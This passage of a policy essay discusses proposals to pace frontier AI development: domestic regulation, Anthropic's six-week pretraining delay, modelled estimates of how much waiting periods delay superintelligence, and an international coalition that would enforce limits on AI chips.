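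VandeHei and Allen reply that small models carry risks too, especially ones that people can download and modify. That may be true, but it strengthens Sacks's objection, because a law that covered small models would impose costs on many more small firms. Lawmakers have to choose between leaving some dangerous models uncovered and burdening many harmless ones. They could reduce the burden by paying for inspections with public funds or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

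Free permits would favour big companies far more directly than audits do. If a company supports a cap but opposes an auction, that is better evidence of capture than its ability to afford an auditor.

Sacks's preferred alternative leaves safety largely to the companies. In September he told CBS News that it was up to developers to make their technology safe and that alarm about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Under that approach, only liability, reputation and the developers' own caution would deter a dangerous decision.

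### Why companies hesitate to wait alone

Many people inside the AI companies doubt that caution is enough. The July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by September, warns that automated research could speed up AI development beyond human control. It says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's response that the world may at some point need to pace AI's advance.

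A simple game shows the pressure they describe. Two companies each decide whether to race or wait, and the table gives one company's payoff for each combination of choices.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they waited. An expected penalty of more than 2 for racing makes waiting the better choice whether or not the rival races. But if the law binds only one company, that company waits and gets 0 while its rival races and gets 4.

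Reputation can change the incentives somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company push others to copy them. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some recruits may praise a practice just to fit in.

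The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, but by early December VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement. They quote Amodei's conclusion that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

Amodei's plan would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each lab with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, under a defined procedure meant to prevent secret and arbitrary decisions. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. States could pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

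### Six weeks in January

Anthropic has taken some of these steps on its own. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

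The AI Futures Project estimated how long such measures would delay advanced AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to study the waiting periods.

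| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | A year to an intelligence explosion |

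The six-week delay has little effect because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap of 15 per cent has the largest effect because it reduces the compute available for research.

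All these estimates come from one research group's models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that AI will greatly accelerate its own development. If progress depends more on large pretraining runs than the models assume, postponing one would matter more. The estimates for the waiting periods depend on the rule staying in force throughout the acceleration, and a single company trying it as an experiment might not keep it that long.

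Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay would erase almost half of it but postpone the danger by only a few days. A rule that made every company wait six weeks would leave Anthropic's lead intact, so a company that wants to slow down has good reason to ask for a law.

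Critics find the voluntary steps inadequate. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that Amodei now proposes slowing to about 85. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) is more generous and points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the delay in pretraining.

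### From one company to every country

A slowdown lasts only until someone outside it catches up. The next table gives rough estimates of how long that would take, and those from Scher and colleagues date from 2025.

| Who stops | Who catches up | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| One American company | Other American companies | Rarely more than a few months (Amodei) |
| All American companies | Chinese companies | About 6 months (Scher and colleagues); rarely more than 6–12 months (Amodei) |
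| The United States and China | The next closest country | Probably a couple of years (Scher and colleagues) |

The second row may understate the time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. They therefore think it may be sensible to bind American companies first and seek an international agreement afterwards. But Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

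Scher and colleagues would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member would forbid training above the agreed limit and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. A domestic agency would punish violators, with penalties proportionate to the offence and large enough to deter it. A technical body would oversee the chips and could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency. After that, the United States and China would have to approve the change.

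Countries would have a strong reason to join, because the coalition would normally approve sales of AI chips to members and refuse them to everyone else. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the coalition banned that too. The Montreal Protocol gave countries a similar incentive by restricting members' trade in CFCs with non-members. The incentive for chips depends on both the United States and China taking part, since a country refused American chips could otherwise look for Chinese ones.

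The proposal treats non-members much more harshly than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. That treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues argue that the world could not safely allow even one such exception with superintelligence. Their proposal would therefore let members act against any country, inside or outside the agreement, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, but they could not annex territory.

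A member suspected of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the coalition's Executive Council then ordered an inspection, the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, and every inspection would need the consent of both, so either could refuse an inspection of its own data centres.

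Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting each power run its own intelligence effort and sharing everything the technical body learns with both. But if one found a secret project in the other's territory, its strongest remedy would be to attack a nuclear-armed state, a threat that is hard to believe unless catastrophe is imminent. Cutting off chips is a more credible threat, but it would hurt China less as its own chip industry grew.

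The proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, so it suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China down.
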